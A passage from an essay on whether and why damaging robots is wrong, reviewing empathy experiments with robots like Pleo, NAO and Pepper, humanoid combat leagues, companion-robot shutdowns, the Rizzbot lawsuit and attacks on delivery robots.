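The experiment supports Sweeney's point less well than the footnote suggests. Sweeney is explaining why people dislike witnessing damage, but before the action the watchers' blood vessels reacted hardly more than those of the harmless group. The watchers reported feeling worse by about as much as the attackers did, so onlookers can be upset, but aversion to performing the action doesn't explain this well.

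The aversion also does not show that an action is wrong. A surgeon's first incision may feel terrible but save a life. Conversely, as Cushman and colleagues point out, signing a torture order or pressing a button to drop a bomb involves no violent movement and may provoke little aversion.

### Separating damage from apparent suffering

When someone breaks a Pleo, an object gets damaged and a character appears to suffer. Other cases involve only one of these, or neither.

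| | A character appears to suffer | No character appears to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage to an object** | Someone breaks a Pleo, which whimpers | Someone breaks a window; robots fight in a combat show |
| **No damage to an object** | A villain stabs a character in a novel; a user deletes an on-screen robot that begs to stay | A user deletes an on-screen robot that shows no reaction |

Comparing the window with the Pleo isolates apparent suffering, since both objects break. Comparing the novel with the Pleo doesn't isolate damage well, because the Pleo is also in the room and its attacker, not an author, decides what happens to it. Comparing two ways of hitting the same Pleo works better. A slap that makes it whimper but leaves it working causes apparent suffering without damage, as in the novel, while a blow with a hatchet causes both. Anyone who finds the slap almost as bad as the hatchet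 blow is reacting mostly to the character.

Deleting the on-screen robot ends a character without damaging anything. If this seems less bad than smashing a physical robot that begs in the same words, the damage may be the reason, but so may the physical robot's presence in the room. Researchers have measured how people respond to physical and simulated robots.

Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments in which Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot. Sometimes the robot did nothing, and sometimes it cried or widened its eyes to look sad. People felt guiltier when it reacted, though the handling was the same. When they could choose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task, most were happy to shake a silent robot but chose the task once it cried. Apparent suffering can make people reluctant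 even when nothing breaks. An experiment on what damage adds would also need a robot that breaks when shaken.

### Robot combat shows

Combat shows are the opposite case because the robots are really damaged but show no pain. On the television show *BattleBots*, crowds cheered while machines sliced, shredded and burned one another. Few of those machines looked like people, but newer shows use humanoids. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained* says the first humanoid fight night with a national audience was in May 2025, when China's state broadcaster had four robots, each about 1.32 metres tall, fight in Hangzhou.

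In July 2026 the robot maker EngineAI opened a league in Shenzhen in which every team uses its T800, a 1.73-metre humanoid. *A damaged robot continued fighting after losing its head-mounted sensors* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives its price as $50,000. During the first bout, a robot called White Eagle kicked the head off one called Matador. According to *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on* (Zhang, 2026), the kick sent the crowd into a frenzy, and Matador kept punching using the systems in its torso. Matador won 3–2.

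HitchBOT and Matador both lost their heads, but people mourned hitchBOT and cheered at Matador's fight, so the physical damage cannot explain the difference. HitchBOT's messages had presented it as a trusting traveller, whereas Matador's team had entered it in a fight whose published rules award five points for a kick to the head or neck. The spectators had also chosen to attend a robot fight, so their cheers do not show that most people would be indifferent. But a crowd can evidently watch a humanoid robot lose its head without being horrified.

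The organisers present the damage as useful. EngineAI's chief executive, whom Zhang quotes, wants competition to feed back into the technology, and a co-founder of Hero Esports, which organised a similar event in Riyadh, spoke of using data from the fights to improve robots. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots battle in inaugural CyberHero event in Riyadh* (2026) also lists damage statistics among the attractions. At a bout in Nanjing in November 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., the robots wore 3D-printed armour that showed damage and that crews could quickly replace. If the fights lead to sturdier robots, the damage is at least partly useful. But the armour was there for the spectators, who could enjoy seeing it break because it would soon be replaced.

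These shows also vary in how much of the violence a person performs. Many operators use a hand-held controller, which should cause little aversion if Cushman and colleagues are right. At a Singapore event in October 2026, martial artists wore motion-capture suits and the robots copied their movements, so each pilot made the full punching movement without hitting anything. People have also fought robots directly. *A TikTok Influencer Fought a Robot in the Octagon* (Prada, 2026) describes a promotional bout in which a human-controlled robot kicked the influencer Frankie LaPenna across the ring. To separate the effect of the movement from that of the contact, researchers could measure stress in people who fight a robot using a controller, a motion-capture suit and their own hands. They should probably not recruit professional fighters, who are used to hitting people.

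### What breaks along with the body

A robot that someone has lived with for years may also have memories and habits that no new robot has. In *Getting to know aibo*, Sony tells owners of its robot dog that the dog's personality depends on how they raise it and will become unique to them. To raise it, they need to subscribe to a cloud service. The loss from an attack therefore depends on where these data are stored and whether anyone can restore them.

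A broken leg on a robot dog is much like a dent in a car if the body is repairable and the data survive. Sony's *Warranty card and follow-up services* offers repairs at the owner's expense after the warranty ends, if repair can keep the robot working. Few owners would think a new leg made it a different dog. But repair also depends on the company. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that people in Japan held mourning ceremonies when Sony stopped repairing its earlier AIBO dogs. After that, a cracked joint that Sony would once have repaired could disable the robot permanently.

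Bryson wants makers to prevent such losses by continuously backing up a robot's "brain" at another site and mass-producing its body. Nobody would then hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. If someone smashed such a robot, its owner would have to replace the body and perhaps retrain the robot, and would lose anything the backup had missed. How much a vandal can destroy depends partly on the manufacturer, but the lack of a backup does not excuse the vandal.

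The owner might still not accept the restored robot as the same one. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that people recognise a particular robot by its body, voice, usual behaviour and shared history with them, and that these do not all count equally. Ru cites a short experiment from 2013 in which a robot's memories were moved to another body. The memories affected how competent people thought the robot was, but were not enough to convince them that it was the same one. An identical body, as Bryson recommends, might help. Ru's theory is untested in relationships lasting years, and it concerns whether users will accept the restored robot as the old one, not whether it is. A technician could load the same backup into two bodies, and they could not both be the robot that broke.

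A robot can also lose its personality while its body stays undamaged. Sony's *Transferring aibo* instructs owners to reset the dog before giving it to someone else. The new owner gets the same body without the personality it developed with the previous owner.

A company can cause this loss from a distance if the robot depends on software running elsewhere. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) describes how the makers of Jibo, a social robot for the home, turned off its online services. Jibo thanked its owners, danced one last time and fell silent. Moxie, a companion robot for children, lost its service when its maker, Embodied, shut down. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a video of children's distress at the shutdown and asked who was responsible. Many blamed the company, and a common suggestion was that such robots should keep some basic functions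 offline. Embodied offered a project called OpenMoxie to keep the robots working, but Yang and colleagues criticise it as too technically difficult for many families.

The effect of smashing a Moxie would thus have depended on when it happened. While the service was running, a child's history might have survived on the company's servers and been moved to a replacement robot if the company allowed it. After the shutdown, an attacker would have broken a robot that no longer worked, but might also have ended the family's chance of reviving it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that users of AI companions already distinguish the companion from the infrastructure that runs it. For a robot like Moxie, an engineer who deleted the only copy of its stored history could destroy more of what made it particular than a vandal with a hammer, without touching the robot or making any movement that feels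 violent.

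## How a robot's body changes people's reactions

To find out whether people react to a robot's physical presence or to damage to its body, researchers can erase the robot's memory and leave the body intact. A physical robot and its on-screen copy then lose the same thing, so if people feel more for the physical one, the cause must be its presence or something that comes with it, such as size or noise.

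### A robot afraid of losing its memory

In a 2015 experiment by Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues, reported in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, each participant sat alone with a NAO, a humanoid robot 57 centimetres tall, and solved a Sudoku puzzle with it while it made small talk. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but participants thought it was acting by itself. After about five minutes it began to jerk, stutter and repeat words. About 15 minutes later it said that it had a computer virus and was afraid of losing its memory if anyone fixed it. If the participant offered to fetch the researcher, the robot asked them not to. The researcher then came in anyway, acting bored, and pressed a pretend reset button on its head. About ten seconds later the robot introduced itself in a new voice and asked for the participant's name.

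Other participants met a virtual NAO with the same voice and movements, either on an ordinary computer screen or in mixed reality, which here meant live video of the real table with the virtual robot added. Right after the reset, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic", "troubled" and "tender", which gave a total between 24 and 120. To check that the story worked, the researchers had also tested a group whose physical robot never fell ill or lost its memory.

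| Robot | What happened to it | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Lost its memory | 12 | 66 | 16 |
| Mixed reality | Lost its memory | 13 | 56 | 11 |
| On screen | Lost its memory | 14 | 55 | 7 |
| Physical | Nothing | 12 | 55 | 9 |

The physical robot drew significantly more empathy than either virtual one. Its lead over the on-screen robot was about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists count as a large effect, but experiments with a dozen people per group often overestimate effects. The group in the first row also has the same average and spread as the memory-loss group in the earlier check, so the researchers probably used the same 12 people in both comparisons. If those people were unusually empathetic, both results would be too high.

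People who saw a virtual robot lose its memory scored about the same on empathy as people whose physical robot lost nothing. Seo and colleagues say the simulations may have drawn no empathy at all, but that testing this would need a separate study. They also note that the virtual robots made no motor noise and looked smaller, but doubt that these differences explain the result.

Nobody damaged the robot's body in this experiment, so it is evidence about the effect of a body's presence, not of damage to it. If presence alone can raise empathy this much, someone who finds smashing a robot worse than deleting it may be reacting to its presence in the room rather than to its breaking. Participants also reported what they felt but not what the feeling was about, so someone upset by the researcher's coldness would have scored highly too.

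Gena, Manini and colleagues (2023), in *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?*, used a similar story about a NAO robot afraid of losing its memory. Participants felt empathy for it and rated its emotional intelligence higher than a control group did. This supports the finding that the story moves people, but not the finding about the effect of a robot's body.

### Other comparisons of physical and virtual robots

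Later work, reviewed in *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020), has produced conflicting results on whether a physical body matters. A meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, concluded that physical robots draw stronger responses than virtual agents, but it left out several studies that had found no difference. Sam Thellman and colleagues found that a robot's influence on people depended on whether they perceived it as a social being, and that a physical body did not make this perception more likely. Keijsers and colleagues (2019), however, found that people punished a physical robot less severely than its virtual replica. That result is especially relevant because it concerns what people did to the robot, not only what they said they felt.

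In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), participants watched someone working with the researchers treat either a humanoid robot or a computer aggressively. They noticed the mistreatment in both cases but sympathised only with the robot, and at most mildly. The computer was also physically present, so the robot's humanoid form, or the behaviour that goes with it, probably made the difference.

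A more recent experiment found no effect of a body, but unlike earlier studies, it measured willingness to help a person. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 60 people talked either to Pepper, a humanoid robot, or to a voice chatbot. Both ran on the language model GPT-4o and used either an empathetic or a neutral tone. The conversation was about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble, and participants then said how many hours they would volunteer to help her.

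The averages were 3.4 hours with the empathetic robot, 4.0 with the neutral robot, 4.6 with the empathetic chatbot and 3.0 with the neutral chatbot. None of the differences was statistically significant. Darwesh and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, and the published test has the degrees of freedom for 30 people, not 60, so the analysis may contain an error. They also measured whether a robot could make people care about Katie Banks, and someone who ignored Pepper's appeal on her behalf might still wince if a stranger hit Pepper.

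### Videos of a mistreated robot

Many studies of robot abuse use videos because hitting expensive robots in front of each participant would cost too much. The best-known are by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues. The first of these, *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012), reports the Pleo experiment that Clark and Fischer discuss. Watching a man attack the Pleo upset the 40 viewers. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the robot cried and made choking noises when the man attacked it, and purred and babbled when he was affectionate. The videos therefore differed in sound as well as in how the man treated the robot.

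The second study, *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014), scanned the brains of 14 people. According to *Humans feel empathy for robots*, a news report on the two studies, the participants watched affectionate and violent treatment of a human, a robot and an inanimate object. The report's subtitle stresses how similar the brain's responses to humans and robots were, but the right putamen, a region involved in processing emotion, responded more strongly to violence towards the human than towards the robot. Fourteen people is a small sample for brain imaging, so the study could easily have missed small differences in other regions.

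People have spent their lives with other humans and hardly any time with robots, so unfamiliarity might explain the weaker response. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot that plays games and shows emotions on a small display. Twenty-six students took one home for five days and were asked to play with it for at least half an hour a day. Before and after those five days, they lay in a scanner and watched videos in which a Cozmo or an actor seemed to receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation.

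The experiment relied on the fact that a brain region responds less when the same kind of event happens twice in a row. If the brain processes a robot's pain much as it processes a human's, seeing one straight after the other should weaken the response. The researchers predicted that this weakening would be greater after five days with the robot. They found neither greater weakening nor a stronger response to the robot's pain.

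Five days may be too short, and the robot may not have expressed pain very convincingly. In a pilot test, viewers rated each video from −5 (most painful) to +5 (most pleasant). The median rating was −4.75 for the actor's most extreme pain and −3.25 for Cozmo's. Some of the difference between people's responses to humans and robots may therefore reflect how well each expresses pain.

Bartneck and Keijsers compared how people judge identical violence towards a human and a robot. They used a spoof video by the film-makers Corridor Digital in which men kick, taunt and finally shoot a humanoid robot. The robot was computer-generated and copied the movements of a human actor, so the same scenes also existed with the actor as the victim. The researchers showed 14 clips of abuse to 127 people online, of whom 68 saw the robot and 59 saw the actor. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale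 from "forbidden" to "required".

The average rating was 2.53 for abuse of the robot and 2.40 for abuse of the human, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". Because the difference was not significant, Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people considered abusing a robot as immoral as abusing a human. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a difference does not show there is none. When they put back the 39 people they had excluded, mostly for finding the clips unrealistic, the gap grew to 0.20 points and came close to significance.

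In two further clips the victim fought back, and viewers found this more acceptable from the human (3.74) than from the robot (2.99). Bartneck and Keijsers infer that viewers had seen the robot as humanlike, rather than simply condemning bad behaviour whoever the victim was. This doesn't follow, because the people who got hit were human in both clips and only the attacker changed. The result suggests that people find it less acceptable for robots to hit humans than for humans to do so, but it doesn't explain why they disapproved of humans hitting a robot.

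The ratings show that people will condemn an attack on a robot that never had a body. They don't measure the effect of a body's presence, because none of these viewers was in the same room as the victim.

### Robots of different shapes

People tend to feel more for robots that look more human. Seo and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Laurel Riek and others in which people watched videos of bad things happening to robots and felt more empathy for the more humanlike ones. But a robot that looks nearly but not quite human can make people uneasy, an effect roboticists call the "uncanny valley". People might therefore care less when someone attacks an eerie robot.

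*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* tested this with 201 people in 2025. Each watched an online video, about 35 seconds long, that showed abuse of one of three robots: a six-legged robot called Spider, a two-legged robot called Two-Foot or a humanoid made by Unitree. Participants then rated the robot and their own feelings, while software used their webcams to count brief angry expressions. The table gives average scores, and higher numbers mean more of each quality.

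| | Spider | Two-Foot | Unitree humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people did to it** | Broke off its legs one by one | Kicked and pushed it over | Hit, shoved and taunted it |
| **How human it seemed** | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| **Viewers' anger** | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| **Viewers' guilt** | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| **Brief angry expressions** | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers found Two-Foot the eeriest, but it made them at least as angry as the Unitree robot did, so eeriness does not seem to have suppressed their concern. The type of robot accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in anger, 4 percent in angry expressions and 3 percent in guilt. The paper's text describes the difference in guilt between the Unitree robot and Spider as significant, but it was not significant by the usual standard. Viewers made so few angry expressions that a handful of expressive people could have produced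 Two-Foot's lead on that measure.

A larger problem is that the three videos showed different acts as well as different robots. Two-Foot's attackers laughed at it and the Unitree robot's attackers taunted it, which might anger viewers whatever the robot's shape. Spider's attacker dismantled it methodically, and several viewers took this for an engineering test. One wrote, "I wondered how many legs it could lose and still move." As with the land-mine robot, people can disagree about whether the same kind of damage looks like torture or research.

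Spider had the worst damage and drew the least anger, which shows that visible damage alone doesn't produce strong reactions. Damage may still matter to people, since Spider also looked the least human.

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appears to report a new study but almost certainly describes the same 201 people as the 2025 paper, so it does not confirm the earlier findings. Both papers use the same three robots, and the number of participants, their average age, the gender split and the ratings of how human the robots seemed all match. The 2026 paper adds a questionnaire on moral outlook. The effect of the robot's type did not differ significantly between people who put more weight on care and fairness and people who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The 2026 paper also identifies the Unitree robot as the G1, a humanoid, whereas parts of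 the 2025 paper describe it as animal-like and four-legged. This casts doubt on the 2025 paper's claim that the robot's shape made people think of animals.

In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues built a robot that users punish by permanently breaking its legs. The robot keeps working as long as most of its legs are intact. Comparing people's reactions to this punishment with their reactions to a scolding could help researchers isolate the effect of bodily damage.

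### Cries and life stories

A robot's behavior can matter as much as its appearance. Most of Marieke Wieringa's participants chose a boring task over shaking a robot that cried. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* adds that most participants thought robots should react realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not acceptable. Wieringa worries that companies will exploit people's reactions, for example by selling a virtual pet that its owner has to pay to feed. Neither Radboud University nor Popular Science gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much difference the sounds made.

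These experiments, part of Wieringa's 2024 doctoral thesis, test how a robot's behaviour affects people better than the Pleo videos do, because the shaking was the same whether or not the robot cried. People in an experiment may refuse to shake a robot because they fear annoying the researcher, but here both choices were allowed and avoiding the shaking had a drawback. Even so, people may have wanted to avoid an unpleasant noise. Comparing the robot's cries with an equally annoying alarm would help to separate pity from irritation.

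A story about a robot can also make it seem more worth protecting, without any change to its body. In a 2015 experiment, Darling and colleagues asked people to hit a small bug-shaped robot with a hammer. People hesitated longer if they had first read a story about the robot's preferences and experiences. Participants who scored higher on a measure of empathic concern also hesitated longer, which Darling and colleagues took as evidence that hesitation partly reflects empathy.

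Even a description of an attack can change what people think a robot is. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) had 429 people, and then another 677, read about a robot called George. In some versions, George could detect and show emotions. Its caretaker, Dr Richardson, either maintained it or deliberately stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Participants then rated how far they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

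In the larger experiment, the stabbing raised the average rating from 2.14 to 2.73 when George showed emotions, and from 1.34 to 1.57 when it did not. People still generally denied that George could feel pain, but less firmly after reading that someone had stabbed it. Across the two experiments, the attack accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while George's emotional abilities accounted for 8 to 14 percent.

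Wieringa and colleagues explain the effect of the attack with the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people think of a wrong as having both a wrongdoer and a victim. When they see an obvious wrongdoer, they tend to assume there is a victim. Participants considered the stabbing about equally wrong whether or not George showed emotions, although they thought the emotional version more capable of pain. Their judgment therefore seems to have depended little on how much they thought George could suffer.

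### What hesitation measures

Several experimenters have told people to attack a robot and timed how long they took to comply, treating a long pause as a sign of empathy. Bartneck, who had used this method in earlier studies, acknowledged in 2008 that his interpretation of hesitation had no empirical basis. Riddoch and Cross (2021) checked the assumption in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* by asking people why they had hesitated.

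Participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper. They drew it, watched it perform movements such as playing an imaginary saxophone, and helped it write a shopping list. Later the experimenter gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet and said that this Pepper would break safely and be easy to repair. Their task was to hit it hard once on the head. As soon as they stood up to do so, the experimenter stopped them and interviewed them.

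Of the 65 people whose interviews the researchers analysed, only three refused to hit the robot, and 44 stood up without any protest. But 37 said that they had not wanted to hit it and complied because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment, and 31 felt relieved when they learned that they didn't have to. Compliance is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind hitting a robot.

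Hesitation is also poor evidence of empathy, because timing it does not separate people who felt sorry for Pepper from people who paused for other reasons. Thirty people needed time to take in the instruction, 25 were worried about the cost, and 18 were distracted by the weight of the mallet or could not believe it was real. Thirteen were afraid that Pepper would react, perhaps by screaming or hitting back. Seven used the pause to plan how to do the most damage.

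The interviews also suggest that people object to damage for reasons unrelated to a robot's apparent feelings. Thirty disliked destroying property in general, and 19 called it wasteful or unnecessary. One participant said smashing a toaster would also be a pointless insult to the engineers who worked on it. But another wondered why hitting Pepper felt different from smashing a computer, and several compared hitting Pepper to hitting a child or a puppy. About half the participants, 33, spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, feelings or the ability to feel pain. Only 16 felt a connection to it, so people can see a robot as a social being without feeling connected to it.

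Interviews also have limits, because people may invent reasons afterwards or give answers that make them look kind. In this study, the experimenter had also accidentally shown a video that described Pepper as four years old. Nobody hit the robot, so the study cannot show how people would have felt once it broke. Riddoch and Cross conclude that researchers should add open questions to the timed hammer test rather than abandon it.

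Three participants recognised the similarity to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which people gave what they thought were electric shocks to a stranger because an experimenter told them to. Another said that they would have refused if a friend had asked them to hit a robot at home, but assumed that a researcher had a good reason. The laboratory can therefore make people more willing to attack a robot than they would be elsewhere, but it can also make them less willing. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that people who know they are being observed want to make a good impression and so are unlikely to bully a robot without instructions.

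Results from laboratories and online surveys may be a poor guide to attacks on the street at night, where attackers choose their own targets and sometimes have friends cheering them on. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, in *I saw it on YouTube*, describe most of the evidence as anecdotal or drawn from a few laboratory studies that do not closely resemble everyday life. They showed 160 people popular online videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a robot vacuum cleaner. This is more realistic for the many people who see robot abuse only online, but the participants were still not in the same room as the robots.

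### From a reaction to a moral claim

Even if better experiments confirmed that people reliably feel guiltier about hurting robots that are physical, humanlike and able to cry, it would not follow that hurting these robots is worse. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* observes that people often treat robots as if they had experiences, whatever they explicitly believe, but this behavior does not show that robots have experiences.

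Wieringa's shaking experiments illustrate why people's guilt may not track how badly they are treating a robot. If it did, the same shake would be worse when someone switched on the robot's speaker. A manufacturer could make its robots matter more morally by adding a recording of sobbing, and a vandal could make an attack more acceptable by first turning down the volume. Hardly anyone would think that silencing a dog by operating on its vocal cords makes it all right to kick the dog.

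Someone might reply that feelings often come before reasons in ethics. Most people felt that kicking a dog was wrong when they saw the dog flinch, without working it out from a theory, and they were right. On this view, a widespread reluctance to hurt robots might be an early sign of something philosophers have not yet explained.

That is a fair reason to take the reaction seriously and look for what causes it. With dogs, the evidence supports the feeling, because dogs have nerves that detect injury and brains that resemble human brains in relevant ways. In a Pleo, we find a tilt sensor and a recorded whimper instead. The experiments with George are another reason for caution. If reading about an attack makes people slightly more likely to think that the victim feels pain, their impression that a smashed robot suffered may come partly from their disapproval, and so cannot independently justify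 it.

The same caution applies when people feel no sympathy for a robot. People who watched Spider were calmer than those who watched Two-Foot, but if robots could suffer, a robot with six legs and no face might suffer as much as a humanoid. If we relied on sympathy to decide which robots to protect, we would protect those with the most appealing designs and overlook the others.

People's reactions also matter directly, because their distress is real whether or not the robot feels anything. In Riddoch and Cross's experiment, 29 participants described feelings such as sadness, stress or guilt after the experimenter asked them to hit Pepper, and one was ready to cry.

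## Who owns the robot and who allowed the damage

A person who breaks someone else's robot wrongs its owner, whether or not the robot can feel anything. Owners have a right to decide what happens to their belongings, and the attacker violates that right. The owner may also lose money, time and the use of the machine. People with no sympathy for robots can accept this objection.

An attacker can violate the owner's right without causing much loss. In March 2026 a pedestrian in Philadelphia sat on a food-delivery robot during a delivery, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). Even if the robot was undamaged, the pedestrian used a company's property without permission.

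The objection that a robot belongs to someone else applies to any property. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, published in Monash Lens, the philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses a woman on a night out in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot called Stampy in the head. Sparrow accepts that an owner may be dismayed when someone damages a robot, but observes that the same is true of a car or a bicycle. Property rights also cannot explain why people feel disturbed when they see an owner abuse his or her own robot.

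### The Rizzbot lawsuit

A dispute in Texas shows how much of the harm in an attack on a robot can be counted as a loss to its owner. Rizzbot is a humanoid robot that walks around Austin, dancing, telling jokes and teasing strangers. On 16 September 2025 it met Darren Jason Watkins Jr., a streamer known as IShowSpeed, during one of his livestreams. Complex's *IShowSpeed Sued for Damaging Rizzbot After Punching Robot Twice* describes the video, in which Watkins puts the robot in a chokehold, swears at it and tells it that it is going to die. When the robot says it is his father, a joke from *Star Wars*, he punches it in the face twice.

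Rizzbot's owner, Social Robotics LLC, sued Watkins and two management companies in Travis County late in 2025, asking for $1 million. In Fox 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed*, the company's lawyer, Joel Levine, said that the robot was a total loss and that the company had to cancel work, including an appearance with the YouTube star MrBeast and one on a national American football programme. Rizzbot's website lists the cost of building each robot as upwards of $15,000. The company is asking for more than 60 times that sum, so most of the claim must be for something other than the hardware.

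Levine thinks the case raises questions that Texas lawmakers never anticipated, such as how to value a robot with a personality and a social media following. This kind of loss is familiar, though its size may be hard to calculate. If someone wrecks a courier's bicycle, the courier loses the bicycle and the income from the next week's deliveries, and a racehorse's value depends on what it can earn. According to Complex, the complaint alleges that Watkins "intentionally assaulted" the robot. Assault is normally a wrong against a person, but any money awarded would go to the company, and neither of its two claims depends on the robot having suffered.

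Levine also told Fox 7 Austin that Rizzbot was working again and had appeared on Jimmy Fallon's show. The original robot could still have been a total loss if the company put the same character into a new body. The television producers presumably wanted the character and would not have cared which body it had. The recovery makes the complaint's description of the attack as a "monumental setback" harder to believe, though it does not undo the loss of any bookings missed in the meantime.

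Provocation would be a weak defence for Watkins. Rizzbot teases people as part of its act, but being teased does not entitle anyone to break the robot. He would have a stronger defence if he could show that the company had agreed to rough play for the cameras. His team did not respond to the station's request for a statement, and the Austin police said their investigation was still open. No outlet appears to have reported a judgment or a settlement.

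### Owners who damage their own robots

Suppose Watkins had bought a Rizzbot and done the same things to it. Nobody could sue him for the damage, but many people who disliked the original video would probably dislike a video of this too, which is the difficulty Sparrow points out.

Someone who thinks damaging a robot is wrong only when it violates the owner's property rights can reply that the dislike is a mistake. On this view, feelings about robots are unreliable evidence of wrongdoing, since a recorded whimper can change them, and the dislike may be only a habit of pity. This reply is consistent, but it implies that an owner who tortures a whimpering Pleo for an afternoon is no more open to criticism than one who takes it to the recycling centre, and few people will accept that without further argument.

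Another reply is that the person who paid for a robot is often not the only one with a stake in it. Parents may buy a robot dog and give it to their daughter, or a nursing home may own a PARO that one resident holds every day. Even an attacker who legally owns the robot may therefore take something from someone else. But this reply does not cover an owner who lives alone and smashes a robot that nobody else has encountered.

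Sparrow grants that upsetting onlookers gives the owner some reason to stop, but not a powerful one, because anything a person does may upset someone, even when it is clearly right. He instead explains the wrong by what the act expresses about the person who does it. Since owners can't be accused of damaging someone else's property, a critic of an owner who damages a robot alone has to rely on waste, the attacker's character or the robot's own moral status.

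### Company robots in public streets

Food delivery robots belong to companies but travel on shared pavements. Uber Eats began using robots in Philadelphia in March 2026. They cost about $10,000 each and have animated eyes that blink and wink. Eighteen days after they arrived, someone kicked one over around midnight. *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) reports that the pair responsible eventually set it back on its wheels. Police told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they were not investigating, but that people who damage the robots could face a charge of criminal mischief or a lesser code violation, depending on the circumstances and how severe the damage was.

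The company owns the robot on the pavement as fully as it would in a warehouse, so kicking the robot still wrongs the company. But the company has put its machine among people who never agreed to deal with it. Lindsay Ouellette, who had used delivery robots in experiments for her doctorate at Temple University, told Billy Penn (2026) that one still took her off guard when it rolled in front of her in the street.

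The company therefore owes passers-by some care in return. In Chicago, an Uber Eats robot shattered the glass of a bus shelter. A woman in Arizona has sued a delivery-robot company, alleging that its robot repeatedly struck and injured her (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*). A person may shove away a robot that is about to run into them, even if the shove breaks it, but mere irritation does not excuse damaging one.

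Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, made a habit of standing in front of Philadelphia's delivery robots and holding them up for a few minutes. Police arrested her for it on 14 October 2026. "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she told Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*. A Pennsylvania law from 2020 treats delivery robots like pedestrians. But a law that lets a robot use the pavement can protect the company's business without giving the robot any rights of its own. When Marvin blocked a robot, she delayed the company, the restaurant and a customer waiting for lunch.

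Prosecutors have used ordinary vandalism law for worse attacks. In August 2025, the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four counts of vandalism against a man accused of damaging driverless taxis, three of them for damage of more than $400. In the last incident, he allegedly stamped on the windshield until it caved in while a passenger sat inside. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports a similar arrest in Los Angeles the following summer. A Waymo is hardly a social robot, since few people talk to one, but damaging either is the same wrong against property. In the San Francisco case, the passenger matters far more than the windshield, and a judge who considers only who owned the car will miss that.

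### Damage with the owner's permission

An owner who freely agrees to the damage has no grounds to complain about it afterwards. Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, has published videos in which its employees kick its four-legged robots and push its humanoid, Atlas, off balance with a hockey stick. The company owns the robots, and the employees are doing their jobs.

Robustness tests check whether a machine keeps working when something disturbs it. When someone pushes a robot, its sensors register the tilt, and its software has a fraction of a second to move a foot or shift its weight before it falls. Engineers have to push the robot to find out how well this works. The test has a good purpose, because a heavy robot that topples whenever someone bumps into it could injure people. It also often does no damage, because a robot that passes regains its balance.

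Some viewers nevertheless complained that the kicks looked cruel. In *Disassembly Required*, published in Real Life, Kelly Pendergrast argues that it is fine to be mean to robots, but admits that the hockey-stick test sets off "all kinds of alarm bells". She imagines Atlas silently storing up the insult. Since someone with her views can react this way, the complaints don't prove that the viewers held any considered belief about robot suffering.

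The complaint against Boston Dynamics is weak because the owner agreed to the test, the test was useful, and there is no good evidence that the robot felt anything. A viewer might still object if an engineer kicked the robot for longer than the test required and laughed as it fell. That objection would be to the engineer's attitude, so the company's permission would not resolve it. Permission also does not remove people's reluctance to damage a robot, as the LIFT13 workshop showed.

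Permission covers only what the owner agreed to. HitchBOT's makers invited strangers to pick the robot up and drive it somewhere, but did not agree to anyone removing its head. Permission must also come from someone with the authority to give it. In Philadelphia, around the time of the robot-sitting incident, somebody wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on an Uber Eats robot. Anyone who did so would have been acting on a passer-by's suggestion, without the company's permission.

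### Destruction as political protest

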